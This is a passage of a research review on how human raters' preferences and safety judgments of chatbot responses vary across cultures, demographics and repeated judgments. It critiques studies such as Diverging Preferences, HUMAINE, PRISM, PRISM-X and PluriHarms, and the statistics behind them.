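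The most extensive re-analysis is *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, by Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026). They searched 1,062 records for safety datasets that reported both raters' demographics and where the raters came from, and found only eight. The eight included D3, in which about 4,300 people from 21 countries rated how offensive social media posts were, and the larger part of DICES. They sorted countries into cultural zones based on the World Values Survey.

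Their likelihood-ratio test, which allows for clustering, compares a model with an intercept for each rater and each item to a larger model that adds either demographics or cultural zones. Demographics improved the fit significantly in six of the eight datasets, and so did cultural zones. In one of the exceptions, 97% of raters came from a single zone. Cultural zones also added information beyond age, gender and ethnicity, so differences in who took part don't fully explain the differences between countries.

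On average, demographics and cultural zones each explained about 5% of the variance between raters, so most of the variation in severity is between people from the same group. Even so, Saakyan and colleagues estimate that about 10% of items are culturally sensitive, meaning that raters chosen without regard to culture would probably rate them safe although people from some cultural background find them unsafe.

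People use rating scales differently, a problem that comparisons between two responses largely avoid. If one group scores harmless items 0 and terrible ones 2, and another scores them 0 and 4, the groups may still agree on which items are worse. In *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters*, Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) therefore measure "responsiveness" to severity instead of comparing average scores. They use either trained raters' verdicts or the rest of the crowd's scores as a reference, then check whether items that a group scores higher are more likely to be unsafe by that reference, and whether the group's scores separate unsafe items from safe ones. A group can do well on both checks while giving low scores throughout. Poor performance is harder to interpret, because the group may be careless or may have a different idea of harm from the reference raters.

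### Why annotators prefer different responses

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) is the most detailed study of how different annotators judge the same pairs of chatbot responses. The researchers obtained the individual votes behind two datasets that had previously released only combined labels. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs with four annotators each, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs with three to five. The researchers counted a pair as diverging if annotators disagreed about which response was better, unless every annotator called it a tie or had only a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 diverged.

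They then read samples of these pairs and identified ten causes of disagreement, which they grouped into four classes. The columns add up to more than 100% because a disagreement can have several causes.

| Class | Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Underspecified request | 20% | 22% |
| Response style | Verbosity | 38% | 44% |
| Response style | Format | 20% | 32% |
| Response style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
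| Response style | Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Capabilities | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | One complies, one refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Both refuse, differently | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Factual errors and broken output | 14% | 24% |

An underspecified request has more than one reasonable reading. For example, when a user told the chatbot to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server (a database program), one response described itself as a robust and scalable server, and the other displayed a command prompt and waited for input. Verbosity is the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets. Format, including the choice between paragraphs and lists, is also a common cause. This fits the large spread in slopes that Movva and colleagues found for prose instead of lists.

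Zhang, Wang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than annotators' mistakes, and that factors such as verbosity, complexity and underspecified requests influence more than 75% of them. The first claim is difficult to establish from split votes, because four people with identical tastes who each chose their shared favourite 88% of the time would still disagree on about 40% of pairs, close to the rate in MultiPref.

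The researchers also inferred the causes from reading the pairs, and they agreed only moderately (kappa just under 0.6, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). They developed the categories on 100 diverging pairs from each dataset, so a figure like 38% could easily be off by ten points. They categorized only diverging pairs, but responses often differ in length when annotators agree too. We would need to know how often that happens before concluding that length causes disagreement.

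### Reward models on divided items

Ideally, a reward model gives two responses similar scores if people are divided between them. Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that standard models don't do this. They trained one on the average helpfulness scores in HelpSteer2, which run from 1 to 5. Its predicted scores for the two responses differed by 1.57 points on average when annotators agreed on the better one, and by 1.34 points when some annotators strongly preferred one response and others strongly preferred the other. They differed by 0.86 points on pairs that most annotators called a tie.

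Part of the problem is that developers usually combine the votes before training, so a three-to-one vote and a unanimous one produce the same label. But Bradley–Terry models trained on every individual vote did no better. A likely reason is that a model has to predict preferences for pairs it wasn't trained on, and it learns which properties people favour on average. If longer answers usually win, it will confidently predict that a longer answer wins, even for pairs where length is what people disagree about.

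The researchers tested how well the gap between the two scores predicted which pairs divided annotators. They report the AUC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen divided pair has a smaller gap than a randomly chosen pair they agreed on. For the Bradley–Terry model trained on majority votes in MultiPref, the AUC was 0.458, slightly worse than the 0.5 expected by chance.

Their alternative predicts a mean and a variance for each response's reward. A response that some people love and others hate can have the same mean as one that everybody finds mediocre but a higher variance, a difference that a single score can't represent. This model picked the preferred response about as accurately as the standard one (66.4% against 66.3%) and raised the AUC for finding divided pairs to 0.615. It would still miss many divided pairs or flag many that people agree on.

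Language models used as judges in chatbot evaluations have the same problem. With one widely used judging prompt, they declared a winner in 73.8% of the MultiPref pairs on which annotators diverged, compared with 73.1% of the pairs on which annotators agreed.

### The shared prompts in Community Alignment

In Community Alignment, at least ten people annotated each of 2,582 prompts. Zhang and colleagues describe it as the first preference dataset, apart from DICES, with overlapping annotators, but MultiPref and HelpSteer2 already had three to five annotators per pair. They included the overlap so that researchers could study how preferences vary on a single prompt and test voting rules on real preferences. Their main analysis doesn't report how often the annotators agreed.

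Ten votes can distinguish near-unanimity from serious disagreement, but they can't measure a split precisely. If five of ten people choose a response, the 95% interval for its share in the wider population runs from about 24% to 76%. Comparing groups on one prompt is even harder. If all five men but only one of five women chose a response, the difference would barely reach a p-value of 0.05, and testing 2,582 prompts would produce many such splits by chance.

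These prompts are valuable taken together, because they provide at least 25,820 choices. A researcher could calculate alpha within and across countries, age bands or political positions over all the prompts that the groups share. Unlike a comparison of slopes, this would include disagreement about properties that Movva and colleagues' 31 features miss.

### Similar averages across groups

A study of advice found more uniform judgments. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) wrote 2,262 short dilemmas with the help of a language model and asked ten people about each. Each dilemma offers two actions, one that expresses a trait such as empathy or assertiveness and one that goes against it. All ten annotators said, for example, that someone who sees a five-minute flash sale on a trip to Iceland should check their savings and work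 schedule before booking. Annotators split evenly on some other dilemmas. The 550 annotators, most from the United States and Britain, could also choose "about the same", which made up 7% of the answers.

For each trait, the researchers calculated each group's support rate, the average share of answers that favoured the action expressing the trait. The rates were very similar across groups. Support for the empathetic action was 42% among both American and English annotators, 43% among men and 41% among women. The largest gaps between the main groups were about six points. For example, support for the empathetic action was 47% among people aged 18 to 34 and 41% or 42% in the older age bands.

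Taubenfeld and colleagues suggest that preferences are fairly stable across demographic groups. This is reasonable for averages, but averages can hide differences on individual dilemmas. If young people favoured the empathetic action more often in disputes with friends and less often in disputes at work, their overall rate could match everyone else's. The researchers also instructed the language model to make the empathetic action clearly better in some dilemmas and clearly worse in others. If a group recognises these clear cases, its overall rate will depend heavily on how many of each kind it saw.

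A stronger test would compare the groups dilemma by dilemma, for instance with the GAI, and the public data should make this possible. The groups might still hardly differ. That result wouldn't conflict with DICES, because deciding whether to book a trip is a different task from judging whether a remark about lynching is harmful, and the annotators in the advice study came mostly from two fairly similar countries.

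### Finding the cause of a split

A split vote doesn't show which feature of an item divided people. Suppose ten annotators split evenly between a long bulleted answer and a short one in prose. They may disagree about length, format, tone or the advice itself, and the vote would look the same in each case. Asking another hundred people would measure the split more precisely but wouldn't explain it.

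Slopes can help because they combine many items. If the people who chose prose here also choose it in other pairs, including pairs where the prose answer is longer, format is a more likely explanation than length. Researchers could test the cause more firmly by changing only the format of one response and showing both versions to the same group.

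## How large group differences are, and whether they predict individual choices

Many of the groups compared so far were small or unbalanced. Larger surveys with broader samples give a better estimate of how much groups differ. They suggest that groups can rank chatbots quite differently, even though knowing someone's group hardly helps predict that person's choices.

### Five countries with similar preferences

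Before collecting Community Alignment, Zhang and colleagues commissioned a survey from the polling company YouGov, which recruited 3,000 people in each of the five countries and matched them to the national population on age, gender, education and region. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as a request for help talking to one's mother, with four short answers to each. Three of the answers expressed different values, one at each end of a scale and one balanced between them. The fourth was an ordinary answer from Llama-3.3-70B.

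For 70% of the prompts, the scale was one of two from the World Values Survey, a long-running international study: traditional to secular values, or survival to self-expression values. Zhang and colleagues scored each choice 0 or 1 if the chosen answer was at one end of the scale and 0.5 if it was balanced, then averaged each person's scores. In all five countries, these averages clustered around the middle, with many people on either side.

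The five distributions were so similar that the two scales explained no variation between countries. This is surprising because the same scales clearly separate countries in the World Values Survey. Zhang and colleagues think the prompts are the reason. The survey's questions cover topics such as God, abortion and national pride, which few people have in mind when they ask a chatbot for something like travel tips.

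The likelihood-ratio test on Community Alignment did find a difference between countries in the preference for traditional, cautious choices. The two results can both be right, because the test can detect differences too small to see in a plot of the two distributions.

Some of the variation within countries must be chance, however. Each person saw about 14 prompts on the two scales, or seven per scale if the prompts were evenly divided. Zhang and colleagues left out every choice of the ordinary Llama answer, which Americans picked 61% of the time and Indians 35%, so a typical American's score on one scale depends on about three choices. Someone who picked at random among the other three answers would score 0.5 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.24 over three choices. If everyone in a country chose at random, their scores would also centre on 0.5, with many people on either side.

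The calculation of τ subtracts this kind of noise, but Zhang and colleagues don't report a similar correction for the survey. A simple check would be to score each person on half of the prompts and see how well that score predicts their score on the other half.

The same problem affects the survey's best-known figure, that the English responses of 21 leading chatbots match the preferences of only 41% of people. A language model judged whether each chatbot's answers were more or less secular, or more or less self-expressive, than the balanced answer. Nearly all the chatbots' average scores were on the secular and self-expressive side. Zhang and colleagues took the lowest chatbot score on each scale and found that 41% of people scored at least that high on both.

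A chatbot's score averages about 20 prompts per scale, while a person's score averages only a few, so people's scores would be more spread out than chatbots' even if people's preferences were identical. The 41% also leaves out the times people chose the ordinary answer. They did so in 35% to 61% of cases, depending on the country, compared with the 25% expected from random choice among four answers. The survey is good evidence that people often choose answers that chatbots rarely write by default, but the 41% does not measure the share of people those chatbots satisfy.

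### Age and the ranking of chatbots

*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) describes HUMAINE, the largest study of how demographic groups rank chatbots. The team at Prolific recruited 23,404 people in the United States and Britain to compare 28 models. Each participant chose a topic and talked to two anonymous models at once, sending every message to both. After at least three turns, they chose the better model overall or called it a tie.

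Petrova and colleagues analysed the results with an extension of the Bradley–Terry model that allows for ties and for differences between groups. The advantage of model A over model B for a particular participant is

$$\eta = (\theta_A - \theta_B) + \frac{1}{\sqrt{3}}(u_A - u_B)$$

where θ is a model's general strength and u is the sum of three adjustments, for the participant's age group, ethnicity and politics. The probabilities of a win for A and of a tie are then

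$$\Pr(A \text{ wins}) = \frac{e^{\eta}}{e^{\eta} + e^{-\eta} + \nu}, \qquad \Pr(\text{tie}) = \frac{\nu}{e^{\eta} + e^{-\eta} + \nu}$$

and a larger ν means more ties. Suppose A is slightly stronger, with an advantage of 0.10, and evenly matched models tie 10% of the time. A wins about 50% of comparisons and B wins 41%. If the adjustments for people over 55 favour B by 0.26, dividing by √3 gives 0.15, so η falls to −0.05. Among these people, A wins 43% and B wins 47%.

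Fitting all three traits together helps to separate their effects. If older people are more conservative, for example, the model can still distinguish preferences that go with age from those that go with politics. It also pulls adjustments towards zero when there is little evidence for them. It has no adjustments for gender or education, so differences on those traits could still influence the results.

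Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first overall, with a 95.6% probability of being the best of the 28 models. Petrova and colleagues measured how much groups disagreed by how far each model's rank in a group was from its overall rank. The average shift was 2.8 places for age groups, 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those aged 55 or over. In Britain it ranked second among the young and tenth among the old.

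A shift of 2.8 places is noticeable but far from a reversal. Two unrelated rankings of 28 models would differ by about 9.3 places on average. Some shifting would happen by chance, because many of the lower-ranked models were too close to separate statistically. Petrova and colleagues don't give uncertainty intervals for the three averages, but they recruited similar numbers for each of their age, ethnic and political groups, so chance should affect all three about equally. Chance could account for much of the average shifts of 1.3 and 1.5 places, but it is unlikely to explain why the shift for age is so much larger.

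Older participants also called ties more often, in 12.5% of comparisons, compared with 9.7% among the youngest. This alone wouldn't change the rankings, because a group that sees every difference between models as smaller still ranks them in the same order.

Differences in topic are a more likely source of error, as in Community Alignment. Participants chose their own topics, most often health, sport, technology and cooking, so comparing age groups within each topic would be a useful check.

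### Regions and languages

PRISM covers a wider range of countries but has far fewer participants. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) ranked the 21 models in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* separately by region. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among US participants than overall. A small Llama model fell seven places in Asia, and a small Mistral model rose seven in Africa.

The regional samples are small, though. Britain and the United States supplied about 300 participants each, leaving about 900 for everywhere else. When Kirk and colleagues drew 100 participants at random, the results were so noisy that the top ten models were nearly tied. Individual scores are noisy too. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* identified 44 cases in which a PRISM participant scored the same response at least 15 points apart on different occasions. If a model's rank shifts by several places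 between regions, this could therefore be partly due to chance.

PRISM also confirms that groups ask about different things. Women and non-binary people talked about gender and LGBTQ+ issues more than men did, older people talked more about elections and travel, and people in every other region asked about abortion less than Americans did. The subject also affected the rankings. The model Zephyr did well in conversations about controversial subjects but not when participants could talk about anything. To reduce this effect, Kirk and colleagues ranked the models on a subset in which everyone had equal numbers of each type of conversation. They also found that participants who happened to ask the same question, such as whether God exists, still preferred different answers, though this doesn't show that their groups differ.

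In *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for groups with opposite preferences on LMArena, a website where visitors enter a prompt and compare the responses of two anonymous models. The site doesn't record who its voters are, so the researchers grouped about 37,000 votes by the language of the prompt (English, Polish, Russian or Chinese). For each pair of models, they calculated how often two randomly drawn groups would prefer different models. For the five most divided pairs, this was 42% to 47% of the time.

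The published percentages for all five pairs match the formula 2q(1 − q), where q is the share of votes cast in languages that preferred the first model. The result can never exceed 50%. In the most divided pair, English prompts supplied 54 of the 86 votes and favoured Claude Opus 4, while the other three languages favoured Gemini 2.0 Flash. This makes q 32/86 and the result 47%. That figure does not mean that nearly half of voters disagreed, because it would have been the same if the English votes had split 28 to 26 or 54 to 0.

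The other three languages had only 5, 10 and 17 votes on this pair. If voters had no preference between two models, the English majority would still be on the opposite side from the other three about one time in eight. With 23 models there are 253 pairs, so some would show this pattern by chance. Prompt language is also a poor substitute for a demographic group, because it affects the task as well as indicating who is asking. For example, a model may lose in Polish simply because it writes the language badly.

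### Predicting one person's choice

Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE* extends the study to June 2026, by which time 23,707 people had picked winners in 50,769 comparisons among 51 models. Prolific tried to predict these picks from features of the conversations, such as length, structure, flattery and quality as scored by a language model. The best predictions were right about 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

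Information about the participant didn't improve the predictions. When Prolific gave a language model both conversations and the participant's explanations of earlier choices, the model's accuracy changed by about one point. Sorting participants into hidden classes with different preferences didn't help either. It isn't clear whether the remaining errors come from tastes that the predictors missed or from people choosing inconsistently.

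Prolific also reports that age, country, education and ethnicity together explain about 1% of how people judge. It describes this figure in three ways:

- In the summary, the 1% refers to how people judge, which means what they give weight to and how readily they commit to a winner.
- In the detailed results, it refers to how much people write in their optional comments. This is the only place where Prolific says what it measured.
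- In a later passage, it refers to predicting how one person will vote.

The 1% is therefore not an established estimate of how much demographics explain people's preferences between responses. The list of traits also leaves out politics and gender. Prolific has a commercial interest in the answer because it sells participant recruitment and is now giving HUMAINE participants psychological questionnaires to explain what demographics don't.

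The same account has better evidence that individuals differ. Besides picking an overall winner, participants compared the models on task performance, style, fluidity and trust. In some decisions the winner was preferred on all four qualities, some decisions depended on only one or two, and in about 17% the participant preferred the loser on at least one. People who showed a particular pattern once were 2.7 times as likely as chance to show it again. The patterns were almost unrelated to demographics, with a Cramér's V of about 0.05 on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1. A person's history also helped predict whether they would call a tie, raising the AUC from 0.56 to between 0.65 and 0.70.

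The five ratings were related to one another in nearly the same way in every age group, ethnic group and country that Prolific compared. This is only limited evidence that the groups understand the questions alike, because two groups could have different ideas of good style and still each tend to prefer the model whose style they think is better.

### Demographics and ratings of text

Researchers have been using demographics to predict ratings of toxic or offensive text for longer. In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) added a layer for each demographic group to a neural network that predicted how individual annotators would label toxic comments. The predictions didn't improve significantly. The title refers to the mistake of assuming that what is true of a group on average is true of its members. If women on average rate a comment as more toxic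 than men do, a particular woman may still rate it as less toxic than most men.

An annotator's demographic group may add little to the predictions of a network that already learns from that annotator's labels. In *Beyond Demographics* (2025), training language models on annotators' gender, age, race and education didn't significantly improve predictions of their ratings, but training on each person's own annotations improved those predictions by a relatively large margin. *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations* (2024) reports that demographic and similar variables explain less than 10% of the variance in human annotations for many language tasks.

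*When the Majority is Wrong* (2023) reports more promising results for predicting toxicity ratings without tracking each annotator's past answers. It finds that three facts about an annotator work about as well as a full profile: their race, whether they think toxic posts are a problem, and which kinds of social media they use. This doesn't conflict with the other results, because only race is demographic, and the opinion about toxic posts is closely related to the rating itself.

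Demographics may be even less useful for predicting comparisons, in which a group's general severity cancels out.

### Describing the user to a model

Some developers and researchers describe a person to a language model and ask it to answer or judge as that person would want. This assumes the model can accurately predict how the person's group differs from others, but recent studies suggest it often can't.

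In *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) had 23 open-weight models rate how polite, intimate or offensive texts were, and compared the results with each demographic group's ratings. Without a demographic profile, the models best matched White and college-educated annotators. In models trained to follow instructions, adding a profile had little effect on average because it moved their ratings closer to those of majority groups but further from those of minority groups.

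In one of their examples, four men and four women rated an angry comment about laws that restrict what women can do with their bodies. The average rating was the same in both groups, but the men all chose ratings near the middle, while the women's ranged from "not offensive at all" to "very offensive". When the researchers told a large Llama model that the annotator was a woman, it gave "not offensive at all" a probability of 84%, though only two of the four women had chosen that answer. Four people are too few to represent women in general, but a probability that high would be wrong for any group that disagrees as much as these women did.

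Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim (2026), in *Demographic Prompting at Scale*, prompted five models with every combination of the demographic traits in five datasets. Agreement with human annotators was usually highest with one to three traits and fell when the prompt included them all. On toxicity, four of the five models did better with some combination than with no profile. On politeness, four did best with no profile, and mentioning race lowered one model's agreement score from 0.35 to 0.25.

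The gains are probably overstated. The toxicity data has eight traits, which can be combined in 255 ways, and the best of 255 prompts will usually beat a single prompt without a profile by chance alone. The decline with more traits is partly an artefact too. There are 56 ways to choose three traits but only one way to include all eight, so the best three-trait score is more likely to be high by chance. Choosing the traits on half the data and testing them on the other half would remove both problems.

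Only real users can judge whether a profile makes answers better for them. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 530 of the original PRISM participants, who returned after two years and talked to four models without knowing which was which. One model had a description of the participant, containing either demographics alone or demographics and a summary of their earlier preferences. Another was a generic model without a description, and the other two had extra training on PRISM data. Participants chose the first response from the model with the description as their favourite 17.7% of the time, compared with 22.0% for the generic model. The model with the description wrote shorter answers, and after allowing for length it was not significantly worse than the generic one, but it was no better.

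### How small differences change rankings

Rankings can differ between groups even when group membership barely helps predict individual choices. In the earlier worked example, one group chose a feature 56% of the time and the other 50%, each three percentage points from the overall rate of 53%. The variance between groups is 0.03², or 0.0009, and the variance of single choices is 0.53 × 0.47, or 0.249. Group membership therefore explains about 0.4% of the variance in choices.

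Knowing a person's group doesn't make a guess about their choice more accurate. Someone who always guesses that people will choose the feature will be right 53% of the time. Knowing the group wouldn't change that guess, because both groups choose the feature at least half the time.

Although a person from the first group picks the feature only slightly more often than not, the feature will win a majority of 1,000 choices from that group more than 99.9% of the time. The random part of each choice mostly cancels out, while the group's slight leaning is the same in all of them.

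Now suppose one group picks the first of two models 53% of the time and the other group picks it 47% of the time. The gap is still six points, but the groups rank the models in opposite orders. A leaderboard contains many pairs this close. If the average win rates of 28 models were evenly spaced from 30% to 70%, adjacent models would be 1.5 points apart. A group's win rate for a model would only need to differ from the overall rate by three points to move that model two places.

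On the same assumption, the average shift of 2.8 places between age groups in HUMAINE corresponds to about four points. This difference explains less than 1% of the variance in single votes. Scores in the middle of real leaderboards are closer together, so an even smaller difference there would move a model just as far. Prolific gives the same explanation for its own results, in which several models rank three or four places higher in one country than in the other.

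The simulated users in PRISM-X also reproduced average preferences better than individual ones. Kirk and colleagues gave GPT-4o each participant's demographics, values and stated preferences, and asked it to rank the four models after reading that person's conversations. The model strengths estimated from the simulated rankings had a correlation of 0.99 with those from the human rankings, though a high correlation is easier to reach with only four models, and the simulation put the top two in the wrong order. GPT-4o identified a person's favourite only 40.1% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. People's own ratings of the same conversations matched the favourite in their rankings 68.8% of the time.

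Demographics explain so little partly because single choices are hard to predict from anything. The most contested preference in Community Alignment is for prose instead of lists. We can estimate from the published slopes (a mean of −0.37 and a τ of 0.42) that knowing every annotator's exact slope would explain about 17% of the variance in their choices between prose and a list of the same length. Always betting on the list would be right about 68% of the time, and knowing the slopes would raise this to 73%. Age explained roughly 1% of the variance in slopes, so it would explain only about 0.2% of the variance in choices, compared with the 17% that information about taste could explain at most.

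Small average differences matter most when one decision applies to everybody, such as which model to release. Kirk and colleagues simulated such decisions with PRISM. They had samples of participants each choose the model they rated highest on average, then measured how well it suited other people. Samples of 10 were more likely than samples of 100 to choose a model with a lower average rating. Models chosen only by men tended to suit everyone else less well.

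In the American data, models chosen by samples of 100 white participants had slightly higher average ratings across the whole population than models chosen by representative samples of the same size, but non-white participants were worse off.

A representative sample can prevent a choice from favouring one group, but individuals may still disagree. In the American sample, even the most popular model was a participant's favourite only 45% of the time when it appeared with three others chosen at random.

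## Evidence from repeated judgments: stable preference or inconsistency

Because inconsistent choices can look like differences in taste, we can't interpret disagreement between annotators without knowing how often people agree with themselves. Suppose each person has some probability p of choosing response A from a given pair. Someone who sees the pair twice makes the same choice with probability p² + (1 − p)². Averaging this over people and subtracting the chance that two different people agree gives a simple result:

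$$\text{agreement with oneself} - \text{agreement with others} = 2\,\mathrm{Var}(p)$$

Var(p) is the variance of p across people. If people agree with themselves 80% of the time and with one another 70% of the time, Var(p) is 0.05, so p has a standard deviation of about 0.22. If both figures are 70%, p is the same for everyone and all the disagreement is due to chance.

Most studies report only how often annotators agree with each other, not how often they repeat their own judgments. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of research reports, and any two agreed 71.4% of the time. The researchers treat this as a practical upper limit on the accuracy of a model trained on these labels. But if the experts had identical tastes and each picked the shared favourite 83% of the time, any two would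 agree about as often, and a model that always picked that favourite would match 83% of their votes.

*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how a lapse can look like a stable difference between people. Two people judge the same claims twice. One, who lacks medical knowledge, rejects a correct claim about vitamin D both times. The same person first accepts that Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth is, then rejects it the second time. The other person accepts both claims both times. The vitamin D error comes from a stable difference between the two people and the Venus error is a lapse, but the second round alone would show the same disagreement on both claims.

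Apparent differences between annotators can shrink when they judge the same texts again. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two annotators scored 250 texts for subjectivity a second time. Their new scores correlated with each other at 0.68, more strongly than either annotator's new scores correlated with their own first scores. The researchers had chosen many of the texts because the annotators first disagreed about them, so we would expect agreement to improve somewhat anyway. Still, it would have been a mistake to read the original disagreements as two settled views of what counts as subjective.

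### Repeating the same comparison

The most direct evidence on chatbot responses comes from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, in which ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and favoured the same response 68% of the time. Participants could also answer "about the same", which they did in 18% of the judgments in the main dataset. Someone answering at random with that share of ties would repeat an earlier preference only 41% of the time, well below the observed 68%. With 75 comparisons, the 95% interval runs from about 57% to 79%, and allowing for clustering would widen it.

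People repeated 34 of 46 choices (74%) when they had called one response "much better" and 17 of 29 (59%) when they had called it "slightly better". This is consistent with stronger preferences being more stable, although a gap this large would occur by chance about one time in six. The researchers then tested their models only on the "much better" choices. From each participant's 100 pairs, they had kept only the 15 in which the chatbot's memory of the user changed the response most. People may be less consistent when the responses are more alike.

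Studies that repeated questions in other tasks found somewhat higher consistency. In *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026), annotators gave the same answer to five repeated questions 82% of the time. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two people labelled passages from research papers twice, partly for whether the passages were annoying. One kept 61 of 80 labels and the other kept 67. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 68%, because the chance of repeating an answer by luck depends on how many possible answers there are and how often each is chosen.

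Researchers can partly check an annotator's consistency without repeating any comparisons. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) proposes looking for cycles, in which someone prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. A person who chooses at random will produce a cycle in a quarter of triples on average. A careful annotator can also produce one, for example by judging two pairs by grammar and the third by fluency. The check requires a separate choice for each pair, so it can't find cycles among the four responses in a turn of Community Alignment, where annotators pick a single favourite.

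People can contradict themselves when only the format of the question changes. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) describes annotators who preferred one response when they compared two directly but not when they rated each separately. Their explanations suggest this happened because they focused on differences when comparing, such as one response sounding "a bit unnatural", and on what made each response good when rating.

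### Near-identical items in PRISM and PluriHarms

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistency in two existing datasets, PRISM and *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026). PRISM's participants scored chatbot responses. In *PluriHarms*, 100 people rated the harmfulness of 150 prompts from 0 to 100, with a question about the weather in Seattle marking the bottom and a request for help with child trafficking marking the top. Li and colleagues deliberately chose many borderline prompts.

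Ghafouri and colleagues found similar items by measuring the cosine similarity of their prompts' embeddings, which is 1 for identical embeddings and near 0 for unrelated ones. In PRISM, they kept pairs rated by the same person with a similarity of at least 0.9. In PluriHarms, where nobody saw the same prompt twice, they used a threshold of 0.7. They called a pair inconsistent if its scores differed by at least 15 points, roughly one standard deviation of the shifts within a person's scores. By this definition, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%) were inconsistent.

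Neither percentage cleanly measures how often people contradict themselves. Of the 136 PRISM pairs, 135 have identical prompts but only 65 have identical responses. In the rest, the person scored two different answers, and a good answer and a bad one need not get similar scores. A robustness check in the same paper uses the same similarity threshold but finds 43,933 pairs, 54.9% of them inconsistent. PRISM participants usually scored several models' answers to their opening prompt, so this larger set probably consists mostly of different answers to one prompt.

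The PluriHarms figure includes differences that the researchers expected. The 673 observations come from only seven pairs of prompts, and in four of these, one prompt should seem more harmful than the other. In one of those four pairs, the first prompt asks how a school records grades and the second asks what personal details it keeps about its pupils. People rated the second 23 points higher on average, which is a sensible distinction, but anyone who rated it at least 15 points higher counts towards the 35.7%.

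The other three pairs are better evidence, because the researchers judged the two prompts in each to be equivalent. About 71% of the paired ratings were within 15 points of each other, and 17% were more than 30 points apart. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to manipulate boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown.

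The average rating for the reactor prompts also fell by 15 points from the first wording to the second. Random lapses would tend to cancel in the average, so people must have reacted to the wording. They may have responded to alarming words, or they may have thought that overriding controls by hand while ignoring alarms was a worse request. The researchers judged the two wordings equivalent, but the result is a framing effect only if the annotators would agree.

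### Non-attitudes and constructed preferences

Survey researchers have known about unstable answers for decades. Ghafouri and colleagues cite the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that people asked the same political questions months apart often gave nearly random answers. He concluded that many had no opinion to report, and their answers became known as non-attitudes. Psychologists later showed that people also construct preferences as they answer, from whatever the question brings to mind. For example, describing a treatment as having a 90% survival rate rather than a 10% death rate changes people's choices.

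The researchers adapted these ideas into four categories and applied them to 44 cases in which a PRISM participant gave different scores to the same response from the same model to the same prompt.

| Category | Meaning | Example | Cases | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The person has no preference but has to answer | A polite reply to "Hello", scored 10, 50 and 100 | 25 | Exclude or give less weight |
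| Constructed preference | The person forms a preference on the spot | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, scored 87 and 54 | 14 | Improve the question |
| Measurement artifact | The person misunderstands the task or isn't paying attention | A response that only repeated the prompt, scored 47 and 1 | 4 | Fix the task or screen annotators |
| Genuine preference | The person has a real attitude, though perhaps not a settled one | Agreement that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person, scored 63 and 85 | 1 | Use for training |

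The 25 non-attitudes are 57% of these 44 cases, but this doesn't mean that 57% of all PRISM scores are meaningless. The researchers selected only cases in which identical responses received scores at least 15 points apart, which excluded stable preferences. To estimate how common non-attitudes are, we would also need to know how many identical responses received similar scores.

The categories also depend on the researchers' reading of each case. They classified all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar exchanges as non-attitudes because they could not think of a preference someone might have about them. But someone might score the same greeting lower when the three beside it are warmer. People can also score everything more harshly on one day than on another, even if their choices between two responses stay the same. Instability in PRISM scores may therefore overstate instability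 in comparisons.

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, gives more striking evidence that people are only weakly attached to their choices. Fifty participants compared chatbot responses and then explained their decisions. In 200 cases the explanation page secretly swapped in the response they had rejected, and in 91% of these they didn't notice. One participant had chosen an answer about why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the other answer as "specific and accurate", although it said that Lucifer is a planet.

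This shows that people's explanations can be unreliable, which is a reason for caution about the written explanations in Community Alignment. People might still make the same choice if they saw both responses again. Someone can forget which of two unfamiliar paragraphs they picked and still pick the same one next time for the same reason.

### Does removing inconsistent annotators change the labels?

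Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing the most inconsistent annotators from PluriHarms reverses the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. They also found that the more consistent half of annotators rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average. If unstable judgments are also more lenient, collecting more of them will not remove the bias.

However, the measure of inconsistency behind these results uses different prompts on the same theme, such as child harm or privacy, rather than repeated or equivalent prompts. For each annotator, the researchers divided the variance of the ratings within a theme by the variance expected in a random set of that person's ratings, and counted a low ratio as consistent.

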